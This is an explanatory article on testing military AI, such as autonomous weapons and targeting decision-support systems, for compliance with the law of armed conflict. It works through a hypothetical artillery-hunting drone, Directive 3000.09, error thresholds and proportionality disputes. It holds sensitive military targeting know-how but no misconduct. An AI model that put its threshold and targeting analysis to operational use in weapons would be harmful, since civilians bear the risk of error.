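# Testing military AI before it is fielded: what simulation and live trials can show about lawful behaviour

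## What is being tested, and what the law requires

Testing military AI means finding out how a weapon or targeting tool behaves, and when it goes wrong, before it is used in war. Armed forces do some of this testing in computer simulation and some on ranges with real hardware. They test for the same reasons any engineer does, and also for a legal reason. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, requires people who plan an attack to consider beforehand what it will do to civilians. They can hardly do that if nobody has examined how the machine behaves.

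"Military AI" ranges from software that predicts when an engine will need repair to software that flies aircraft. Two kinds of system matter here because they directly affect who or what is attacked.

### The systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the wording of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the same core in the definitions that the Red Cross, campaign groups and many states use. The definition depends on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the software is, so it includes some decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines.

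The Israeli Harpy is a present-day example, listed among AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It circles over an area until its sensor detects a radar transmitter, then dives onto it. People choose the area and launch the weapon, but the weapon selects which radar to attack. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator can watch it and call off the attack, because the attack would go ahead if the operator did nothing. A guided missile that flies itself to a target a person has chosen does not count as autonomous. US policy calls it semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

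In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported that states had no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. By November Lundgren and Wood cited one from the UN expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva. It is close to the American wording but adds the condition that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They think it is too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The dispute matters less to testers than to diplomats, because testers need to know which functions run without a person.

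A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but leaves the decision to attack to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. Human Rights Watch writes that US forces reportedly used it with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The software and its user together produce an attack, so testing the software alone covers only part of the process.

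Suppose an army buys an armed drone built to find and attack artillery. An operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone. It searches the area inside the box and attacks whatever its image-recognition software labels as an artillery piece. The drone is an autonomous weapon system under the definition above.

### Three rules on attacks

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

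**Distinction.** Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Articles 51 and 52 forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy howitzer in a firing position meets both conditions, while a barn normally meets neither unless a howitzer is kept inside it. In case of doubt, Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that a house or school is not in military use. Article 41 protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend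 themselves, so a uniform alone does not show that its wearer may be attacked. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

**Proportionality.** This rule applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to estimate both the harm and the advantage, so the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes the assessment as one that a reasonable military commander makes before the attack and that nobody may judge by hindsight. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Australia and Belgium have declared that they count the advantage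 from the attack as a whole, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. On that reading, destroying one howitzer may count as a greater or smaller advantage than it would if assessed alone.

**Precautions.** Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to put the other two rules into effect. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to try to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

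How much the duty to verify requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". Canada's declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database explains it as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Austria treats the information actually available to the commander as decisive. Belgium adds that the relevant information is whatever was available and feasible for the commander to obtain, a qualification that matters for AI tools. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use the resulting shortage of time as an excuse. The organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI in targeting decisions, and its argument is an interpretation of the article, not settled law. But the duty to verify would seem to mean little if an attacker could reduce it by buying faster software.

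By mid-2025 the Protocol had 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. So both Maven and the Harpy come from states outside the treaty.

Customary law also binds those states to the three rules. It arises from the general practice of states when they follow that practice as a matter of obligation, and it does not depend on joining a treaty. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) sets out the rules identified by a large International Committee of the Red Cross study of state practice. They include distinction, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and the main precautions, both in wars between states and in civil wars. One precaution, the duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least among those of similar military value, is only "arguably"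 custom in civil wars. The core rules for the artillery drone are therefore much the same whether or not its owner has joined the Protocol.

The duty to review weapons does not clearly bind every state. A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the Protocol requires every party to conduct these reviews. Henckaerts lists no such duty among the rules on weapons, but the omission proves little because the study did not examine the customary status of every treaty rule. States outside the treaty may still review weapons. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), cite national law, policy, and a state's own reading of its general duty to implement the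 law of war as reasons to do so. Whatever the reason for the review, the reviewer has to be able to foresee the weapon's effects in its normal or expected use, and for an AI system that ability has to come mostly from tests.

### Kinds of test

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the system against its specification. For the drone, engineers might run the recognition software on thousands of stored images, then fly the aircraft with a dummy warhead over a few parked guns. The people who built the drone often operate it in these tests, and when something breaks, they fix it and fly again.

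Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers now draw the box on the map, perhaps while tired and with a poor radio link, and an opposing force hides its guns under nets and moves them after dark.

Both sorts of testing can involve verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it suits its owner's intended use. Suppose the specification requires the drone to recognise nine out of ten howitzers in daylight from two kilometres. A trial that counts correct recognitions verifies this. A drone that passes might still fail validation because the enemy moves its guns only at night, or because the fields in the intended area are full of irrigation machinery with long steel pipes that the drone could mistake for guns.

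For some kinds of software, engineers can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Human Rights Watch notes that these formal methods are hard to apply to AI, especially to systems with probabilistic outputs. Evidence of reliability therefore comes mainly from simulation and operational tests, which give a partial picture. It is also harder to guess where a system might fail outside those tests when nobody can explain how it got from an input to an output.

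A system that keeps learning in the field presents a worse problem, because it is no longer the system that was tested. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not undergo the testing needed to field them permissibly. US policy is less absolute and requires new tests after any change to a system's operating state, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Stress testing adds a deliberate search for conditions in which the system fails. An ordinary trial mostly samples the conditions its planners expect. In a stress test, they try difficult conditions such as low sun, smoke, a gun half under a tree, a plywood decoy or a jammed satellite signal, and then combine several of them. The same US policy partly reflects this idea by requiring autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

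Because the testers were looking for failures, the results can't be read like those of an ordinary trial. If the drone fails in 30 of 100 stress cases, its failure rate in war is not necessarily 30 per cent. The results do describe the conditions in which it fails, and a commander can use that description to set limits on its use. If the testers find no failures, the drone may be robust or they may not have searched thoroughly. To tell which, a reader needs an account of where they looked.

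### Behaviour in a test and conduct in war

All these tests measure how a system behaves in circumstances the testers chose. The law governs what people decide and do in unplanned circumstances, and whether their conduct is lawful depends on the facts of each case. This is the central difficulty in using test results as evidence of lawful behaviour.

Suppose the drone finds and hits a howitzer beside a road in 19 out of 20 flights on the test range. In the war, there is a similar gun beside a similar road, which is empty at six in the morning but full of families leaving the next town at eight. The drone behaves identically at both hours, but the attack may be lawful at six and unlawful at eight. Whether it is lawful depends on how many people are on the road, what the gun was about to do, and what the commander knew or could feasibly have found out, none of which is measured by the drone's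 success rate on the range.

Trials are also scored using information a commander would not have. Testers know what every object on the range is because they put it there. Canada's declaration, for one, rules out judging commanders on information that came to light afterwards. A strike on a farm vehicle counts as an error in a trial. In war, the same strike might break no rule if it was an honest mistake made after every feasible check, but it could equally result from checking nothing. A correct hit can also be unlawful if the commander expected excessive civilian harm and launched anyway. Error counts from trials are therefore evidence about compliance, sometimes strong evidence, but they do not measure it.

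Human Rights Watch argues that the duties to verify, to weigh and to limit harm all assume that the attacker can foresee with sufficient confidence how the weapon will perform. Test results are part of what the attacker knows, so they affect what the attacker can foresee. If trials showed that the drone mistakes fuel tankers for self-propelled guns, a commander who sends it over a busy motorway can hardly claim that its strikes on tankers were unexpected.

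Human Rights Watch also draws the stronger conclusion that an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot lawfully use it against people or objects, even if no civilians are harmed. This seems right for towns and roads, but it probably goes too far as a rule for every use. An attacker can limit the effects of a poorly understood weapon by other means, such as by confining a drone to a stretch of desert that reconnaissance has just shown to be empty of civilians.

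### Three claims about a system

People who argue about military AI often conflate three claims, and a phrase such as "compliant with the law of war" can mean any of them.

*The system performs to specification.* This is an engineering claim, and testing comes closest to settling it, at least for the conditions tested. Its legal value depends on what the specification covers. If the drone's specification doesn't mention ambulances, a lawyer can't use even a perfect result to judge how the drone will treat them.

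*The system can be used lawfully.* This claim means that there are some circumstances in which using the system would comply with the law. That is a low standard, which an ordinary rifle meets. A weapons review assesses this claim and can also identify the circumstances in which use would be unlawful. The Lieber Institute article warns that an overly narrow approach, such as a strict focus on whether a weapon is "prohibited", may make reviews less useful. Test evidence helps most with the wider question of which circumstances make use unlawful. A system does not have to meet its specification to be used lawfully. For example, a drone that falls short of its performance targets at dusk may still be lawful to use at noon.

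*The system will be used lawfully.* This is a prediction about people. It depends on who draws the box on the map and how good their intelligence is, whether commanders respect the testers' recommended limits, and whether civilians have returned to an area that was empty last week. Trials that include operators and commanders give some evidence about this, but tests of the machine alone give very little. Human Rights Watch cites unnamed critics of the 2026 campaign against Iran who attributed targeting errors and civilian casualties to over-reliance on AI. If they are right, the software may still have met its specification throughout, and a lawyer who had found beforehand that American forces could use it lawfully may have been correct.

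## Turning legal rules into requirements a test can check

Before any trial of the artillery drone, lawyers and engineers have to break the law down into things the drone must do, and word each one so that a trial could show the drone failing. Engineers could not test a requirement such as "The drone shall comply with international humanitarian law", because it specifies no behaviour to observe and no result that would count as a failure. The requirements that lawyers and engineers write determine much of what the later tests can prove.

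The drone searches for self-propelled artillery, meaning guns built into their own tracked or wheeled vehicles. It carries a daylight camera and a thermal camera, and it attacks by diving onto its target and exploding. An operator watches the video over a radio link and can cancel an attack until shortly before impact, but the drone does not need permission to attack.

### From a legal rule to a test

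The translation has five parts: a legal rule, a machine function that serves the rule, a quantity testers can measure, a threshold for that quantity, and a test that measures it. For the rule of distinction, the function is recognition, because the drone must label self-propelled guns as targets and leave civilian vehicles alone.

A software function usually covers only part of a legal rule. Recognition software that works from appearance will label an old gun outside a museum as a target, although the gun normally isn't a military objective. The commander who sets the area where the system may operate therefore has to account for the museum. A good specification records this responsibility, because otherwise the engineers may leave such checks to the commander while the commander relies on the software. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage and recognising surrender are even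 harder to specify, since people often disagree about the right answer.

Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the drone labels correctly, is a poor measure because a useless drone can score highly on it. In a box containing 10 guns and 1,000 civilian vehicles, a drone that never labelled anything a target would be right about 1,000 of the 1,010 vehicles, an accuracy of 99 per cent.

The false-positive rate, the share of things that are not lawful targets which the drone labels as targets, is a better measure. But a low rate can still be dangerous. Suppose the drone recognises 9 of the 10 guns and mislabels 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. In that box it would label 9 guns and about 10 civilian vehicles as targets. Its precision, the share of the things it labels as targets that are lawful targets, would be 9 in 19, or about 47 per cent. With the same software and the same guns but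 only 20 civilian vehicles in the box, the expected number of false targets would fall to 0.2 and precision would rise to about 98 per cent.

A requirement for precision therefore has to state how much civilian traffic it assumes. To reach 95 per cent precision in the crowded box, the drone could mislabel no more than about 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000. The specification also has to define what counts as one case. The camera may pass over the same van thirty times as the drone circles. If errors were independent, a 0.1 per cent chance of error on each pass would come to about 3 per cent per van. They rarely are, because a van that resembles a gun in one image will probably resemble one in the next. Testers should therefore count vans rather than images.

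Some targets can't be identified by appearance alone. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks, which both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, wants testers to run recognition systems against thousands of such ambiguous scenarios. That would show how often a system's identifications are wrong. But if the trucks look identical, testing can't make appearance a sufficient basis for an attack, so the requirement has to call for other evidence, such as what the people in the trucks are doing. Self-propelled guns are an easier case because civilians don't drive them.

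### Six requirements for the drone

The same steps produce the drone's other requirements. The thresholds below are invented, to show the form that such requirements take.

| Legal basis | What the drone must do | What testers measure | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Tell self-propelled guns from civilian vehicles | Share of civilian vehicles it labels as targets | At most 1 in 2,000 | Flights over mixed traffic that the developer has never seen |
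| Protection of medical units and transports | Hold off from anything marked with a protected emblem | Share of marked vehicles it would still attack | At most 1 in 2,000 | Flights over marked vehicles, including tracked ambulances, some with dusty or half-hidden emblems |
| Precautions, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks | Attack only inside the box and before the time limit | Distance from impact to boundary; attacks after the limit | No impact within 100 metres of the boundary; no late attacks | Flights near the boundary under satellite jamming |
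| Duty to cancel or suspend an attack | Break off on the operator's command | Time from command to turning away | 2 seconds or less for 99 commands in 100 | Commands at different points in the dive |
| The same duty, when the operator cannot act | Break off by itself when the link fails | Time without a signal before it breaks off | 3 seconds | Full and partial failures of the link |
| Commanders' duty to prevent and report breaches | Record its decisions and the operator's commands | Share of attacks an outside analyst can reconstruct | All | Analysts work from the record alone |

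The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical units and vehicles, but their legal protection comes from their medical work, so an ambulance without a visible emblem is still protected. A system that recognised every emblem would still satisfy only part of the rule. Painted emblems may also barely show in thermal images, which matters at night.

Emblem recognition matters when the drone has already mistaken an ambulance for a gun, which is most likely with the tracked armoured ambulances some armies use. If the drone makes this mistake with 1 in 200 of them and then misses 1 emblem in 10, it would wrongly attack 1 in 2,000, just meeting the threshold, provided the two errors are independent. But dust and smoke make both errors more likely at once, so testers have to measure the two functions together.

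The limits on area include a 100-metre margin because fragments can hurt people outside the box even when the drone stays inside it. Testers also need their own measurement of the aircraft's position. If jamming shifts the drone's computed position by 400 metres, its log will show a correct flight inside the box while the aircraft is over the next village. The specification must also state what happens if the time limit expires halfway through a dive.

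Whether an operator can stop a drone strike depends on timing. A drone diving from 600 metres away at 50 metres per second hits its target in 12 seconds. If the operator needs 4 seconds to notice a school bus and react, the link adds 1 second and the drone takes 1 more to turn away, the bus has to be visible at least 6 seconds, or 300 metres, before impact for the operator to abort in time. A bench test of the abort button would miss most of this. An average stopping time would also mislead, because it can hide the few slow responses that matter most.

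When the link to the operator fails, nobody can cancel the attack, so the drone has to break off by itself. If it waits too long, it may carry out an attack unsupervised, but if it breaks off too soon, the enemy can defeat it with brief jamming. Partial failures are harder to handle than complete ones, because the picture on the operator's screen may freeze while the drone still receives a signal that the link is working. After breaking off, the drone also has to come down somewhere with a live warhead on board.

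Article 87 of Additional Protocol I makes commanders responsible for preventing and reporting breaches, which is difficult if nobody can find out why the drone attacked. A flight recorder would help, though no article of the Protocol requires one. This drone destroys itself and any recorder aboard, so it has to transmit its record before impact, over the same link that jamming may have cut.

### Why abstract norms are hard to specify

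Turning legal rules into testable requirements takes considerable judgement, even for one fairly simple drone. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a talk given in Brussels, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to a mismatch between abstract norms and technically complicated systems. Many people who have to apply these norms lack legal expertise, so they struggle to turn them into concrete specifications. They may invest in the wrong things or even specify features that break the law. People who know the norms, meanwhile, may not know which technical, operational or institutional factors bear on them, and reviews then overlook factors that matter.

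Kwik's other explanation is that the law depends on context. In response to the claim that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish, he asks what follows if someone uses it in a desert. The drone's limit of 1 in 2,000 also depends on context, because it assumed 1,000 civilian vehicles in the box. A much worse recogniser might be acceptable in empty desert, while 1 in 2,000 may be far too lax beside a road full of refugees. Every requirement therefore needs a stated operating envelope, meaning the places, times, weather, targets, civilian presence and enemy countermeasures for which the system is meant.

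Kwik's proposed remedy is a toolkit, planned for open release in the last quarter of 2026. It starts from the legal norms, lists factors relevant to them, explains how to evaluate each factor, and maps relationships among the factors, such as trade-offs and dangerous combinations. One factor is the delay before users can notice harm the system has caused. Engineers writing a specification for the drone could easily omit this factor, but it matters because a drone that blows itself up stops filming on impact. The toolkit could help people find missing requirements, but it would not set an acceptable error rate.

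In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) propose addressing much the same gap by having defence firms take in legal and operational advisers, who would comment on designs when the company wants them to. A lawyer could then object to a bad draft requirement before the firm builds a drone to meet it. But a firm could ignore the advice or never ask for it, so the buyer would still have to check the requirements independently.

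### The criteria in US Directive 3000.09

Some of the translation already exists as policy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is more specific than the law and less specific than an engineering specification. It calls for testing, together with training and doctrine, that gives "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will do the following:

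- function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures;
- complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

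The provision on time and area is almost a testable requirement already. When the link is down, the drone can't receive further operator input, so its only option is to end the engagement. "Function as anticipated" takes more work, because testers can check it only if they write down before the flight what they expect the drone to do. Testing against an adaptive adversary requires an opposing team that can change its decoys after learning which ones fooled the drone.

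The directive requires tests to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a weak weapon could pass if its programme set weak requirements. Before development begins, senior officials must also verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, but the directive gives no measure of those risks. It also does not mention protected emblems, so the drone's second requirement has to come from the law itself.

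What the tests count depends on two definitions. "Failure" includes human error, loss of communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as broken hardware, so a programme office cannot dismiss a wrong strike by pointing out that the enemy caused it. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

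The second definition depends heavily on intention. If a commander deliberately sent the drone to destroy a civilian vehicle and it did so, the attack would be unlawful but would apparently not count as unintended. Tests against this definition mostly show whether a weapon does what its users want. The directive deals separately with whether their aims are lawful, through legal reviews and duties on the people who authorise and operate the weapon.

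It also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Working quickly makes it harder to meet the duty to retest after changes, which is meant to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Wood and Hamilton write that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version, and that small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour significantly. An update that stops the drone attacking plywood decoys might also change how it labels combine harvesters, so the army would have to repeat all the recognition tests, not just the one with decoys.

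The directive applies to weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A stand-alone decision-support system therefore seems to fall outside it, even if its recommendations lead directly to attacks.

These criteria may soon change. The 2023 version was still the most recent when the Congressional Research Service described the policy in March 2026. In June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego then warned, in a letter announced by his office, against any revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, but on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still cited the existing directive and discussed revising it as one of the fashionable remedies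 for slow procurement. That suggests no new version had appeared by then but doesn't rule one out, so anyone applying the 2023 criteria should first check for a replacement.

### What a test can measure of the five ethical principles

The directive also holds AI in weapons to five principles that the department adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are too general to test as written, so two offices must formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

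Testers can measure a good part of the *governable* principle, which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The drone's stopping times are direct evidence of that ability. The principle also requires the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which is much harder to test because someone first has to think of the consequences.

The *Traceable* principle requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Testers can check whether records exist and whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision from them. The principle also requires personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. An exam could measure what operators know about the drone, but someone would have to decide how much is appropriate.

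*Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Tests can measure part of this by comparing error rates between groups. For a system that identifies people, the groups might be men and women, or people in different kinds of dress. For the drone, they are kinds of vehicle, and an average error rate can hide large differences between them. Suppose 1 civilian vehicle in 20 is a tracked drilling rig, and the drone mislabels 1 per cent of the rigs and nothing else. Its overall false-positive rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, so it passes, although the drillers face twenty times the average risk. Equal error rates would not be enough either, because they could be equally high for every group.

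To be *reliable*, a system must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. For the drone, that means testing inside its operating envelope. The June 2026 memorandum also requires AI to be robust, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". On that definition, testers should also find out what the drone does when wind carries it out of its box or when snow falls in a region where the specification assumed none.

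*Responsible* mostly concerns people, who must use appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI. A test can show that the operator had the time and information to exercise judgement, but not that a particular officer will do so.

### Choosing the threshold

The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate. Because it bans indiscriminate attacks, some rate must be too high, but no treaty states the figure. Directive 3000.09 doesn't state one either. It gives a senior official oversight of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It also ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of a mistake. This is sensible, since a larger warhead or a busier road should mean a stricter limit. Callahan asks for "an extremely high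 degree of confidence" that a system can distinguish targets from civilian vehicles, but also gives no number.

So every threshold is a choice, and the people who make it need something to compare the drone with.

**A human operator.** Testers could show the same footage to trained operators and require the drone to make no more errors than they do. This comparison is attractive because the alternative to the drone is often a human operator, and armies already rely on human judgement in attacks. But the result depends on which operators take part and in what conditions. A rested operator does better than an exhausted one, and an operator who is unsure during a real attack can wait, ask a colleague or fly closer, which a test using fixed recordings doesn't allow. The comparison also leaves out the number of attacks. If the drone makes a quarter as many errors per attack but is so cheap that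 the army launches ten times as many attacks, it will cause two and a half times as many wrongful strikes.

The drone can be compared with an existing weapon that the army might use instead, such as ordinary artillery fired at the gun's position. This comparison captures all the harm to civilians, including harm from shells that miss, and it fits the duty under Article 57 to choose means of attack that avoid or minimise civilian harm. However, a programme office can pick a weapon that makes the drone look good. The drone may look precise compared with an artillery barrage but risky compared with a guided missile whose crew watches the target throughout. For attacks that the army would never have attempted without the drone, the fair comparison is with no attack at all.

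The requirement that the drone mislabel at most 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 is an **absolute limit**. A buyer can write it into a contract, and it doesn't become easier to meet when human operators or older weapons perform badly. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and a strict limit could exclude a drone that would harm fewer civilians than the shelling it replaces. Testing can't confirm that a drone meets a limit of zero, because no finite number of trials can show that it will never make a mistake.

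Absolute limits seem right for the boundary, the stopping times and the records, because engineers can control these fairly closely and there is often no useful human comparison. Recognition probably needs two thresholds. The drone should do at least as well as trained operators with realistic time and equipment, so that it does not replace people with something worse. It should also stay under a fixed limit on expected wrongful strikes per mission within its operating envelope, because matching the operators could still mean a high error rate.

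Whoever chooses the numbers should record the reasons for them before the trial. A reviewer has good reason to distrust a threshold that was first recorded after the trial and is just above the drone's measured error rate.

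## Legal and ethical judgements that have no agreed right answer

Testers can score how well a drone recognises vehicles by comparing its labels with the vehicles they parked on the range. For several of the rules on attacks, they have no agreed right answer to compare with the system's output. Two competent lawyers can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, and no further measurement would settle their disagreement. But these rules also have a factual part, which testers can score against known facts, as they do with vehicle recognition.

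### Facts and judgements within each rule

To help judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, testers can check the estimate of harm by setting off a warhead near a mock house. They can also check some of the estimated military gain, such as how long an enemy battery takes to replace a lost gun. Comparing the two is hard because lives and military gain have no common unit. Erlanger (2023) explains in *Proportionality in Gaza Is Not About Evening the Score* that the law does not compare the numbers of dead and wounded. An attack that kills two civilians can be excessive even though one that kills ten may be lawful.

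Whether a precaution was feasible depends partly on fuel, time and the sensors available. Suppose a second pass over the target halves the drone's identification errors but gives the gun crew a one-in-five chance of driving away. Testers can measure both effects, but deciding whether the attacker had to accept that risk requires a judgement about what a force owes to civilians.

Testers can measure how often recognition software is wrong, but the Protocol doesn't say how large a chance of error amounts to **doubt**. The software usually attaches a confidence score to each label, and testers can check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 in every 100 objects labelled as guns with 90 per cent confidence are guns. States also disagree about how much doubt is required. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies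 to people only where substantial doubt remains.

For people near the gun, the relevant facts are mostly posture and movement. Actors on a range can raise their hands, wave a white cloth or lie still, and testers can count how often the software detects them doing so. But posture doesn't always show whether Article 41 protects someone. A man walking away from a gun with empty hands may be surrendering or taking a break. A soldier lying beside it may be too badly wounded to fight or taking cover.

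Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Software might recognise a man in ordinary clothes carrying shells to a gun, and most lawyers would say that he is taking a direct part. Lawyers disagree about the driver who brought the shells to the village that morning, and a clearer image of the driver would not settle the disagreement.

### Estimating harm to civilians

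Many armed forces use collateral damage estimation to predict civilian harm before a strike. Analysts mark the area that blast and fragments could reach and look for houses, schools and other protected places inside it. They see whether a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack would spare those places. If not, they estimate casualties from the type of building, the number of people likely to be inside at that hour, and the share of those people the weapon would probably kill or injure. In US practice, the result helps determine how senior an officer must approve the strike.

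Suppose five people live in a house 15 metres from the gun. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being at home, and anyone at home has a 10 per cent chance of dying if the drone hits the gun. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3.

Engineers can validate the blast and fragment figures on a range. Occupancy is much harder to validate, because refugees may have tripled the number of people in a house since the last survey. Investigators can also compare estimates with deaths after real strikes. A hundred strikes with estimates of 0.3 deaths each should cause about 30 deaths, and if they cause 60, the estimates are too low. High estimates are harder to check this way because commanders tend to call off those strikes, leaving few results to compare. Deaths also go uncounted when nobody from the attacking force visits the site.

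Even perfect validation would not settle whether 0.3 expected civilian deaths is excessive. Armed forces sometimes set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must ask a superior. This threshold is a policy about who decides, not a standard for what is excessive. If a machine always respected it in tests, that would show only that the machine follows the policy.

### How far experts agree

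If experienced people mostly reached the same verdicts, testers could use those verdicts as a standard. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues examined whether they do in *Unreliable protection*. They questioned 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much collateral harm to civilians would be legitimate. The researchers tested whether the experts agreed, whether relevant factors affected their answers, and whether irrelevant details did too, such as the order of the scenarios or a number mentioned just beforehand.

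The experts took relevant factors into account but still disagreed. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to the coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths.

The result makes it harder to get an agreed set of right answers from experts, but two written scenarios can't show that experts disagree about everything. Someone who would accept at most 3 civilian deaths and someone who would accept 30 would both reject an attack expected to kill 50. Experts also seem to agree more about which facts matter. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon found that judgements of proportionality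 responded to the facts that ought to affect them.

A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person acting. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, would rather examine the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Testers have no obvious way to assess virtue, so Cohen's proposal is more useful to them. They can check, for example, whether an estimate of harm reached the commander in time.

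### Whether testing can cover the judgement itself

Some critics doubt that anyone can validate these judgements in a machine. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. This seems too pessimistic about estimating harm, which analysts already do by a fairly mechanical procedure. It is more convincing about weighing that harm against military advantage, because an error rate has no meaning without a correct answer.

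No army has tested a human commander's judgements of proportionality against agreed right answers either. Armies accept this because they can ask commanders for their reasons, overrule them and punish them. That is a good argument for leaving the judgement with a person, though it doesn't show that people judge well.

An army might reply that the machine never has to make the judgement, because a commander makes it before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. On this view, the drone's commander decides in advance that hitting any self-propelled gun in this area during the next 40 minutes would be proportionate.

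This works well in empty country. In a village, it depends on how long the commander's information stays accurate, which testers can study. If surveillance of similar villages shows that one empty yard in ten has people in it 20 minutes later, a 40-minute authorisation is hard to defend. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also continues after launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an autonomous weapon may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Nobody then makes another judgement after launch, so the one made at launch has to cover everything the drone might meet.

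If a machine makes or recommends such judgements, testers could give the same cases to a panel of experienced officers and lawyers and compare the answers. If 19 of 20 panel members would refuse to attack and the machine attacks, testers can reasonably count that as a failure. If the panel splits 11 to 9, testers have no agreed answer to score the machine against, and the specification should require it to refer the case to a person.

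Comparing a machine's judgements with those of an expert panel can show little more than that the machine avoids judgements almost every expert would reject, and a careless comparison shows less. If panel members' limits on acceptable civilian deaths range from 0 to 20, a machine could choose nearly any number and stay within the range. A report that says a system "agreed with experts" should therefore also state how far the experts agreed with one another and how many cases the testers left unscored. Officers from one army may agree because they attended the same courses, which is a reason to include officers from other forces and humanitarian lawyers on the panel.

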